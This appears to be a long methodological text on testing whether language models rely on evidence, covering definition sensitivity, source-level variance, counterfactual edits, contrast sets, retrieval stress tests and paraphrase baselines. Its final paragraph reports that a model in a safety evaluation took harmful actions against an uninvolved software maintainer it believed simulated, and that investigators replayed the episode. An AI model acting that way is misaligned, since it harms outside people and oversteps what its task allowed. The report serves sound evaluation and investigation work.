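A cleaner way to measure the effect of a rule is to keep the same texts and change only the definition. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave language models competing published definitions of six concepts. Google's Gemma 4 31B labelled 9.1% of 3,249 texts as protests under the strictest of five definitions and 68.6% under the loosest. A text describing nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike counted as a protest under the 2021 edition of one codebook but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes strikes.

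Some of these changes might come from wording alone, so Mamaev and colleagues also paraphrased definitions without changing their rules. On average, Gemma labeled 39.5% of texts differently when the definition of protest changed, and 5.6% differently when only the wording of a definition changed.

For hate speech the same figures were only 3.4% and 1.6%. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), labels under different definitions of hate speech also disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations in 1,000. But Mamaev and colleagues drew their hate-speech texts at random, and no model labeled more than 3.3% of them hateful under any definition, whereas they chose the protest texts to include borderline cases. The effect of changing a rule depends heavily on how many borderline cases a dataset contains.

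Before attributing the drop in accuracy to the model, the firm should relabel a sample of the emails under the rule it used for the notes. Alternatively, it could state each dataset's rule in the prompt. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) warns that if developers also train on such prompts, a rule that always appears with the same dataset could become a shortcut, because it identifies the dataset.

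### When the wording is unfamiliar

Of the possible reasons for a fall in accuracy, unfamiliar wording is the hardest to distinguish from a shortcut using scores alone. Suppose half the emails are about late parcels and the firm has two models. One compares the dates, but only in formats it knows. It can read the dates in 56% of the emails and gets all of those emails right. It guesses on the other 44% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 56 + 22 = 78%. The other model answers "late" if the text mentions an apology and "on time" otherwise. Customers mention an apology in 56% of the emails about late parcels and in none of the rest, so this model's accuracy is 28 + 50 = 78%.

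The two models would have the same source drop and the same target drop. The first needs training on more date formats, while the second has never used the dates. The firm could discover this by editing the dates in notes that both models can read.

Calderon and colleagues found some signs that vocabulary matters. They measured how much word frequencies differed between each pair of domains and compared this with the target drop of the fine-tuned models. The rank correlation was 0.73 for sentiment analysis and 0.54 for sentiment towards particular aspects, but between 0.02 and 0.38 for the other five tasks. Even the high correlations don't show that the models used the evidence rather than a shortcut, because a shortcut based on certain words will also stop working when the vocabulary changes.

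The types of error a classifier makes can suggest why its accuracy fell. On the three sources that Wang and colleagues held out together, the classifier missed only 37 of 839 malicious Skills but flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. They conclude that it failed mostly by treating unfamiliar styles of benign Skill as malicious. That narrows down the problem, but it doesn't show what the classifier was responding to in the Skills it got right.

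### Why the number of sources limits precision

Suppose the firm tests one model on K new sources, with n items from each, and averages the K scores. That average is uncertain for two reasons. Some sources suit the model better than others, and the n items are only a sample of each source. If the sources are themselves a random sample from a larger population, then

variance of the average = between-source variance / K + within-source variance / (Kn)

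The within-source variance for items that are either right or wrong is about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Take an accuracy of 80%, a standard deviation of 10 points between sources, and three sources with 1,000 items each:

0.10² / 3 + (0.8 × 0.2) / 3,000 = 0.00333 + 0.00005 = 0.00339

The standard error is the square root of this, about 5.8 points. Almost all of it comes from differences between sources, so collecting more items from the same three would hardly reduce it. Spreading the 3,000 items over twelve sources would reduce it to 3.0 points. Treating the 3,000 items as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is eight times too small.

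In practice the firm must estimate the 10 points from its three scores. The usual 95% interval for their average then extends 4.3 standard errors, or about 25 points, in each direction.

A spread of 10 points isn't extreme. The four macro-F1 scores from Wang and colleagues have a standard deviation of 19 points, or 18 after adjusting to an even class mix. Held-out accuracy in Fomin's study ranged from 43% to 99.6%.

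With one held-out source, the formula gives a standard error of about 10 points. The firm couldn't calculate this from its own test, because one score doesn't show how much scores vary between sources. Suppose the model gets 78% on 1,000 emails. It may average 78% across all new sources and hardly vary. Or it may average 90% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and do worse than average on emails. Testing it on another 10,000 emails would measure its accuracy on emails more precisely, but the firm needs texts from other sources to tell these two cases apart.

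## The counterfactual edit and what it measures

Suppose a model that compares dates and a model that looks for an apology both score 78% on the emails. The firm can tell them apart by changing the dates in a note and leaving the apology in place. Only the model that compares dates will change its answer.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe such edits in notation from causal inference. Let Z be one factor of a text, and let X(z) be the text as it would be if Z had the value z and everything else were the same. If f is the model, the test is whether

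f(X(z)) ≠ f(X(z′)).

If the two outputs differ, the model's output on this item depends on Z. Veitch and colleagues apply the notation to factors that should not matter, such as the cuisine in "tasty Mexican food" when the task is to judge sentiment. They call a model *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing Z never changes its output. The notation also works for evidence, where the output should change. If Z is the arrival date, then X(5 March) is "Promised 3 March. Arrived 5 March. Apology sent." and X(2 March) is "Promised 3 March. Arrived 2 March. Apology sent."

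To test whether a model depends on the dates, the firm has to change them and keep the rest of the text fixed, even if the result is a note that a clerk would seldom write. If the parcel had really arrived on 2 March, the clerk probably wouldn't have apologised, so a realistic note would have different dates and no apology. A model that relies only on apologies would change its answer on that note, and the firm would wrongly conclude that it uses the dates.

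Normally only one version of a text exists, so somebody has to write the other. This is simple when the edit changes a date and harder when it changes a broad factor such as the quality of a meal. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different, which turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five people then rated each text. In one of the paper's illustrations, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, and the version with terrible lobster gets two.

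Abraham and colleagues measure the effect of an edit as the difference between the model's output scores for the two versions, so they can see how much the output changes as well as whether it changes. The human ratings show how much it should change. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change to the noise level raised it by 0.72. A model that reacted equally to both would depend too much on noise or too little on food.

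### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

The firm needs both answer-changing and answer-preserving edits, because a model can pass either kind for a bad reason. Here is how four possible models would classify the note above and two edited versions of it:

| What the model does | Original (correct: late) | Arrival changed to 2 March (correct: on time) | Apology deleted (correct: late) |
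|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the dates | late | on time | late |
| Looks for an apology | late | late | on time |
| Always answers "late" | late | late | late |
| Answers "late" only if the dates show it and there is an apology | late | on time | on time |

The model that always answers "late" passes the answer-preserving edit even though it ignores the note. The last model passes the answer-changing edit because it uses the dates, but it also depends on the apology. Only the model that compares the dates gets all three versions right.

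Changing the arrival date to 6 March would reveal little, because the parcel would still be late. A model that compares the dates and a model that does not use them would both answer "late" again. An edit can show whether a model depends on the dates only if it changes the correct answer.

### Four ways to score the pairs

Suppose the firm takes 1,000 notes, half of them about late parcels, and edits the dates in each so that the correct answer is reversed. It could then report any of these:

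- The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the model's answer changes.
- *Accuracy on edited items* is the share of edited notes that the model classifies correctly.
- *Retention of the old answer* is the share of edited notes on which the model still gives the answer that was correct before the edit.
- *Pair consistency* is the share of pairs on which the model gets both versions right.

When there are only two possible answers, retention is 100% minus the accuracy on edited items. When there are more, retention becomes useful because it distinguishes a model that keeps the old answer from one that makes a new mistake. An agent in Zhang and Li's study showed retention when it still answered PECAM1 after they had deleted that gene.

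The other three measures can come apart even with two answers:

| What the model does | Accuracy, original notes | Accuracy, edited notes | Flip rate | Pair consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "late" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each note | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Looks for an apology | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Compares the dates, but swaps them in 20 notes | 98% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

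On an ordinary test with equal classes, a constant answer and a coin flip both score 50%. They score lower on pair consistency, which counts a pair only if both answers are right. One version of each pair is late and the other is on time, so a constant answer gets exactly one right and scores 0. A coin flip gets both right in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. More generally, a model that answers "late" at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%.

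These floors hold only for answer-changing edits. If the firm deletes apologies instead, a model that always answers "late" is right on both versions of every late note, so its pair consistency is 50% and its flip rate is a perfect 0. Random answers can also look stable, since a model that answers "late" at random 90% of the time gives both versions the same answer in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this quantity as its chance level for agreement.

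That paper also sets out how accuracy and flip rate are related when the edit preserves the answer and there are two possible answers. Let R be the share of pairs with both versions right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with exactly one right. Then

average accuracy = R + U/2

and the flip rate is U. A flip rate of 10% therefore fits a model that is right on both versions in 90% of pairs, and it also fits one that is wrong on both in 90%. For answer-changing edits the relation is reversed, since the answer flips when both versions are right or both are wrong. That is why the model that swaps dates has a flip rate of 100% despite its 20 double errors.

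The two accuracies don't determine pair consistency either. If a model gets 90% of the original notes and 80% of the edited notes right, its pair consistency can be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The firm therefore has to record which answers belong to the same pair.

Errors unrelated to shortcuts also lower pair consistency. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets both versions right in 81% of pairs. Adding versions lowers both the score expected from random guessing and the score of a good but imperfect model. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that random guessing on ten versions of a five-option question would get all ten right about once in ten million tries.

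### Contrast sets

Pairs like these became a common way to test language models after *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presented them for ten existing datasets. A *contrast set* is a test item plus one or more slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer.

Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, first listed the abilities it was meant to test, then edited items from the test set by hand with those abilities in mind. For DROP, a set of reading questions that involve numbers and dates, one edit changed the dates of two events to reverse their order, much as the firm does with its notes. The researchers kept the edits small so that the correct answer would change but any shortcuts in the original would remain. They didn't check their edits against a model while editing,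 since that would have biased the set towards that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours.

Gardner and colleagues then tested a strong model of the time on each dataset. Six of the ten results were:

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
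| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Reading with numbers and dates | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence fits two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | What a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Values in the last column aren't comparable between rows, because BoolQ has about five edited versions per original and IMDb has one.

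Gardner and colleagues don't estimate how often the IMDb classifier gave the same answer after an editor reversed a review's sentiment, but their three figures make this possible. If accuracy on the original versions of the edited reviews was about the same as on the whole test set, the classifier got exactly one version right in (93.8 − 77.8) + (84.2 − 77.8) = 22.4% of pairs, and it hardly ever got both wrong. There are only two possible answers and the edit reverses the correct one, so under that assumption the classifier gave the same answer to both versions of more than a fifth of the reviews.

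The UD English result is worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". There are only two reasonable choices, so random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time. The parser did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost always chose the same attachment for a given combination of words, regardless of the rest of the phrase.

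To check whether the models scored lower simply because the edited items were harder, members of the team answered at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets, leaving out pairs they had written. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models' scores on the same four datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. Greater difficulty explains some of the models' drop on Quoref but little of it on the other three.

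Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer on an edited item shows that the model fails to follow the task's rule near that item, but right answers on a few edits don't show that it follows the rule everywhere.

### RAG-Stress: editing a passage the model may not need

Language models often know the answer before they read the evidence, and in those cases a correct answer shows very little about whether they used the evidence. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, study this in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a system gives the model documents along with the question. They first ask each question without documents, then supply a passage in which they have edited one assertion to support a particular wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer is "Tomb Raider" and the edited passage supports "Uncharted".

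Their main measure, the *misleading rate*, covers only the questions the model answered correctly without documents. It is the share of these on which the model switches to the wrong answer that the edited passage supports. Leaving out the other questions avoids counting errors the model would have made anyway as effects of the passage.

Zhou and colleagues ran every question under two instructions. The "strict" one tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they look mistaken. The "soft" one lets it overrule them with what it already knows. Four of the fifteen systems had these misleading rates on trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage:

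| System | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1, an agent trained to use search | 49.6% | 41.3% |

Averaged over all fifteen systems, the strict instruction raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the dataset.

Zhou and colleagues treat a switch as a failure because the new answer is false. This is right if the task is to state facts about the world. But the strict instruction makes the passage the evidence, so the edit changes the correct answer to "Uncharted". By that standard, GPT-5.6 made the required switch only about a fifth of the time, even though it answered 91% of all the questions correctly with the unedited passages. A benchmark designer therefore has to decide which answer counts as correct after the edit.

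Six annotators checked 1,000 of the edited passages, 200 from each of five datasets. Two judged each edit independently, and a third settled disagreements. The edit supported the intended wrong answer in 94.6% of cases, kept the relation the question asks about in 94.1%, read fluently in 94.7% and left no trace of the original answer in 97.1%. Only 88.1% passed all four checks, with a low of 86.0% for HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Restricting the analysis to the edits that passed all four moved the average gap between the two instructions only from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so flawed edits don't explain the gap. They matter more for absolute scores, because if about one edit in eight is defective, even a model that always followed the passage might score well below 100%.

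The result also depends on how much the model must process the evidence to answer. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changes values in database tables and measures how much accuracy falls. For GPT-5.4-Mini the gap was 0 points when the question asked for a single cell, 10.1 points at the next level of difficulty and 18.9 points at the hardest, so a test limited to simple look-ups would have found no gap. The paper also warns that a small gap means little for a model that does badly on the original tables, since it has less accuracy to lose.

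### EviScope: one question with four sets of evidence

Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, keeps the question fixed and gives each of 40 questions four sets of documents. One question asks for the year of the Sichuan earthquake:

- A passage gives the year as 2008. The model should answer and cite the passage.
- The same passage comes with unrelated ones. The model should answer and cite as before, so this edit is answer-preserving.
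- Only the unrelated passages are left. The model should decline to answer.
- The original passage comes with another that gives 2010. The model should report a conflict.

*Quartet consistency* extends pair consistency to four versions of a question, and a model meets it only if it responds correctly to all four. A model that always answered from the supporting passage would succeed on half the items but have a quartet consistency of 0.

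Deswal tested three models with two prompts. The plain prompt asks for an answer with citations and allows the model to decline or report a conflict. The other asks the model to classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting before answering.

| Model | Prompt | Answer accuracy where an answer exists | Quartet consistency | Answered despite the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain | 73.8% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
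| Qwen2.5 7B | Classify first | 73.8% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 70.0% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 85.0% | 10.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 91.2% | 85.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 91.2% | 87.5% | 5.0% |

A developer who looked only at answer accuracy would choose the second prompt for Llama because it raises accuracy by 15 points. That prompt also makes Llama answer most of the questions whose documents contradict each other.

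Qwen's errors show why a flip rate would be a poor substitute here. With the second prompt, Qwen answered the earthquake question correctly from the supporting passage. When Deswal removed that passage, Qwen reported a conflict, although nothing was left to conflict with. A flip rate would count this change even though the new response was wrong. This was Qwen's usual mistake with that prompt, and it correctly declined to answer only 8 of the 40 questions without support.

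Two outside annotators labelled the 160 items without seeing the intended labels, and their answers matched those labels about 99.7% of the time. The edits are therefore cleaner than those in *RAG-Stress*, but the benchmark is tiny. One question changes the score by 2.5 points, which is the whole difference between Gemini's scores on its two prompts. A model can also fail a quartet by citing the wrong passage, so a failed quartet doesn't always mean that the model didn't respond to the edit.

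### Changing the rule instead of the evidence

Some tests with "counterfactual" in their name change the rules of a task and leave the evidence unedited. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) writes a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for the conditions under which the task is done. Most of its tests change w and keep x the same. For instance, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary base 10 but 62 in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine.

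*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as the true function from inputs to outputs, so by that definition base-9 addition is a different task. In the parcel example, the equivalent would be to leave the note unchanged and tell the model to allow three days' grace. The correct answer changes from "late" to "on time", but a model that still answers "late" may depend entirely on the dates.

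The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 100% of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When Wu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. GPT-4 could hardly have solved 1,000 different base-10 sums without depending on the digits, so its low base-9 score isn't evidence that it ignored them. It also gave the next number after a given one in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so it didn't simply misunderstand what base 9 is. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on the base-9 sums rose to 88.4%, which suggests that it mainly lacked practice with base-9 addition.

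Newer models have had similar trouble with changed rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems came with rules that contradict known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. It concludes from the models' written reasoning that they recited what they had memorised. The drop alone could also mean that the changed rules were harder to apply.

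A designer can make such tests fit the definition by widening the task. If the task is "apply whatever rule the prompt states", the stated rule is part of the evidence, and changing it is an answer-changing edit. The designer should then report the result as dependence on the instruction, not on the dates or digits.

### Changing the name of the source

Suppose the firm writes "From a customer" above an office note and changes nothing else. This edit can show whether the model treats a statement differently when it is labeled as a customer's. But the note is still in the clerk's words, so the edit can't show whether the model can read customers' writing, and it can't replace a held-out-source split.

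Germani and Spitale (2025) made this kind of edit in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four language models wrote 4,800 short statements on disputed topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one with no author named and nine with different attributions, such as "a person from China" or another language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

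With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, the Chinese label raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.2 points.

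If the task is to judge the statement itself, the author's nationality is irrelevant and these edits preserve the correct answer, so every such change is an error. But a source label is sometimes relevant. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, place or thing that disagreed on one fact. They used the same plain format for both tables, so that style could not affect the result, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added source labels. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals, though repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

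Those tables don't show which fact is true, so a model can use only the labels to choose. Schuster and colleagues measure the model's preference without marking either answer as correct. The parcel firm would face the same choice if a clerk wrote 5 March and the courier recorded 2 March. Before scoring an edit to either author's name, the firm would have to decide whether its rule for lateness gives priority to the clerk or the courier.

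## When an edit misleads about dependence

Suppose the parcel firm changes "Arrived 5 March" to "Arrived 2 March", and the model's answer changes from "late" to "on time". The firm concludes that the answer depends on the arrival date. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The edit changed the arrival date and nothing else that affects the model.
2. The answer was different after the edit.
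3. The answer would have stayed the same if the firm had run the model again on the original note.

Now suppose the answer stays "late", and the firm concludes that the model doesn't use the arrival date. This argument needs more:

1. The edit changed the arrival date everywhere the note gives it.
2. The model accepted the new date.
3. The change was large enough to matter, and the firm's measure could have registered a response.
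4. The answer was the same after the edit.

The first premise of the positive argument is never strictly true for text. The premises of the negative argument can all be true, but the firm has to check them.

### Every edit also changes the wording

The firm can't change a date in a note without changing words, and it can word the new date in several ways, such as "Arrived 2 March", "Arrived 02/03" or "Came a day early". If the model outputs "on time" for one version and "late" for another, changing the arrival date has no single effect.

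In causal inference, *treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt edits generally violate this assumption. The paper describes each edit as a *compound treatment*, which combines the factor of interest with the particular words that express it. When the output changes, either part could be the cause.

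Some factors are spread over many words. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* changes a person's gender in a biography by editing pronouns, gendered nouns, honorifics, first names and the names inside email addresses. A new first name may also suggest a different age or nationality. The study's mathematics task is much easier to edit because the shortcut is a single sentence of opinion that the researchers can replace or remove.

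The firm could write each edit in several ways and check that the model's answers agree. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much the output changes when only the wording changes.

### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

They use a *paraphrase baseline* as their main comparison and call it an adjusted paraphrase. For each item, they measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit changed. They then have a language model reword the original, changing about the same share of tokens but keeping the meaning. In one patient's message of 58 tokens, swapping the gender changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

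An edit has to be compared with a paraphrase that changes about as much text, because larger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. Rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. A one-word edit compared with a paraphrase of half the text would seem to have little effect, whatever its real effect.

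The first test used 919 exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, excluding questions where gender matters medically. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 14.9% of the questions. The matched paraphrases changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.27). Without that baseline, the 14.9% would look like a serious gender bias.

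A 70-billion-parameter version was less sensitive to both edits, at 7.4% for the gender swap and 6.0% for the paraphrase. Here the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender did seem to have some effect of its own, though one much smaller than 7.4%.

To compare an edit with its baseline, the firm should look at the same notes under both. Suppose it changes the dates in 1,000 notes and the model's answer changes on 140. The matched paraphrases change the answer on 130:

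| | Answer changes after paraphrase | Answer stays the same after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes after date edit | 80 | 60 |
| Answer stays the same after date edit | 50 | 810 |

The model responds to both edits on 80 notes and to neither on 810, so those notes don't help to separate the effect of the date from that of the wording. Of the remaining notes, the model responds only to the date edit on 60 and only to the wording edit on 50. If the two edits had equal effects, the difference between those counts would have a standard error of about √110, or 10.5. A difference of 10 is therefore no evidence that the model responds more to the date than to a change of wording.

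*MedPerturb*, a 2025 benchmark of medical prompts, shows how much a baseline can change a published conclusion. The paper reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. They made four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. They used five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests.

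After a correction for the number of tests, only five showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, all for colorful language on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, that edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question for either model.

The gender comparison is fair because 98% of its paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended length. The style edits often rewrote more than half the text, and many of their paraphrases changed too few tokens to match. This mismatch makes an effect easier to find, so the five significant results are slightly less certain. Yang and colleagues don't expect the mismatch to explain those results, because half of the paraphrases for colorful language reached at least 97% of the intended change.

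An easier baseline would have given a different result. Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with adding one irrelevant sentence, about a family member coming to the appointment. Even on the larger model, colorful language changed answers 10 points more often than that sentence did, compared with 2 points more often than the matched paraphrase.

Running the same prompt repeatedly is an even weaker control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect against the paraphrase. (The two tests also used different statistics, which may account for some of the difference.)

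None of this shows that the models ignored gender. With only 100 patients, the tests could have missed a modest effect. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high and hide real effects. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means only that they could not distinguish the edit from the baseline.

To check that the method can find a strong effect, they swapped the gender in the same descriptions and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age had no clear effect on the answer to that question.

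### Shifts that rarely change an answer

A flip rate captures an edit's effect only when the edit changes the model's preferred answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still prefers "yes", so the edit does not count as a flip.

Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities for each item. One of their measures is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, or JSD. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

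JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) over the answers k. JSD is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 if they have no overlap. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02.

For each item i, they subtract the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the edit:

Δᵢ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

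A paired t-test then checks whether the average of these differences exceeds zero by more than chance would explain. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. JSD's advantage was largest where a model gave almost everyone the same answer. On one of the *MedPerturb* questions, the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients, so a small effect had almost no chance of flipping an answer.

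The difference matters for detecting bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, so a developer looking only at flip rates might conclude that the model was essentially unbiased. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 on average, which reduces the odds by nearly 40%. The answers rarely changed because the model usually favored one profession by too much for a shift of this size to reverse.

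They estimated that shift with a regression that records the direction of each swap. Neither JSD nor a flip rate captures direction. Suppose one edit raises the log-odds of "late" by one unit in every note, while a paraphrase raises them by the same amount in half the notes and lowers them by that amount in the rest. The two could have the same average JSD, although only the first consistently shifts the model towards one answer.

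This weakens one of the null results. *DiscrimEval*, an older benchmark, has models make decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on two Llama models and compared 14 changes of profile with matched paraphrases. None of the changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases. But on the larger model, describing the person as Black rather than white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00, and none of the five measures they used would fully reflect a consistent shift in one direction. They left out the regression because the profiles don't form simple pairs of opposites. The null result shows that the size of the change was not unusual for a rewording, which is compatible with a bias in one direction.

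JSD also requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which the developers of many closed models don't provide. A firm that uses such a model could estimate them by running each prompt many times, but this would cost more.

### When the note gives the date twice

An edit can also miss a dependence that exists. Suppose a note reads "Promised 3 March. Arrived 5 March. Apology sent. Customer signed for it on 5 March." The firm changes one of the two arrival dates to 2 March, then the other, then both:

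| What the model does | No edit | First arrival date changed | Second arrival date changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "late" if either arrival date is after the promised day | late | late | late | on time |
| Uses only the first arrival date | late | on time | late | on time |
| Looks for an apology | late | late | late | late |

If the firm changes only one date at a time, it can't tell the model in the top row from the one that looks for an apology. It has to change both dates to see that one of the models depends on the arrival date.

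Changing a single date also leaves a note that contradicts itself, so the firm can't score that edit as answer-changing. An editor can look for such problems before running the test. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), a language model writes the edits and then comments on whether each one created an inconsistency or contradiction.

Long documents often repeat their evidence. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about reports, financial filings and other long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark gives a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the answer also appears in the text on that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

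In their main sample from that benchmark, 19.5% of questions had at least one such copy outside the listed evidence. The true share is probably higher, because a language model did the original search and missed copies that two human reviewers later found.

Yuan and colleagues then took questions with copies that a model had answered correctly, and hid either the listed evidence or every copy they had found:

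| Model | Questions | Still correct, listed evidence hidden | Still correct, all known copies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

The samples are small, but for every model the difference is too large to be due to chance. Someone who hid only the listed evidence would conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol hardly used the document on these questions. Hiding the copies as well shows that at least 40% of its answers depended on the fact in question. The remaining correct answers could come from copies that nobody found, from memory or from guessing.

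Hiding text also can't show which copy the model read. A model that reads the chart first and uses the sentence only if the chart is missing will give the same answers as one that does the reverse. Changing the value in one copy can reveal a preference, as it does in the table of parcel notes for the model that uses only the first date, but it also makes the two copies contradict each other.

The same problem affects methods that delete one passage at a time to find out what an answer is based on. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, compared this method with human annotations of the relevant evidence. They trained a small classifier to predict the effect of each deletion from a model's attention to the text, and it found the annotated evidence better than the deletions did. The two methods performed about equally on questions where removing a single passage could significantly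 change the prediction. The classifier did better on other questions, such as those with duplicate evidence or those the model could answer without the text.

A model's memory can act as another copy of the information, one the researcher can't edit. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deleting text and measuring how much less likely a claim becomes can reveal the claim's origin. Deleting one passage gave an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Deleting all the supplied text raised this to between 0.62 and 0.75. According to the paper, a model may still produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so the drop in likelihood is small whichever source it originally used. This is less of a problem with parcel notes, since a model is unlikely to have memorised when a particular parcel arrived.

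### When the model does not accept the edit

A model may process the new evidence and reject it, as some models did in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Human checks of the edited passages, like the ones in that study, can't detect this because they only assess whether an edit is sound.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this difficulty when it investigated an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against an uninvolved software maintainer, whom it had described as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulated environment with no internet access to find out whether that belief explained the model's behaviour.

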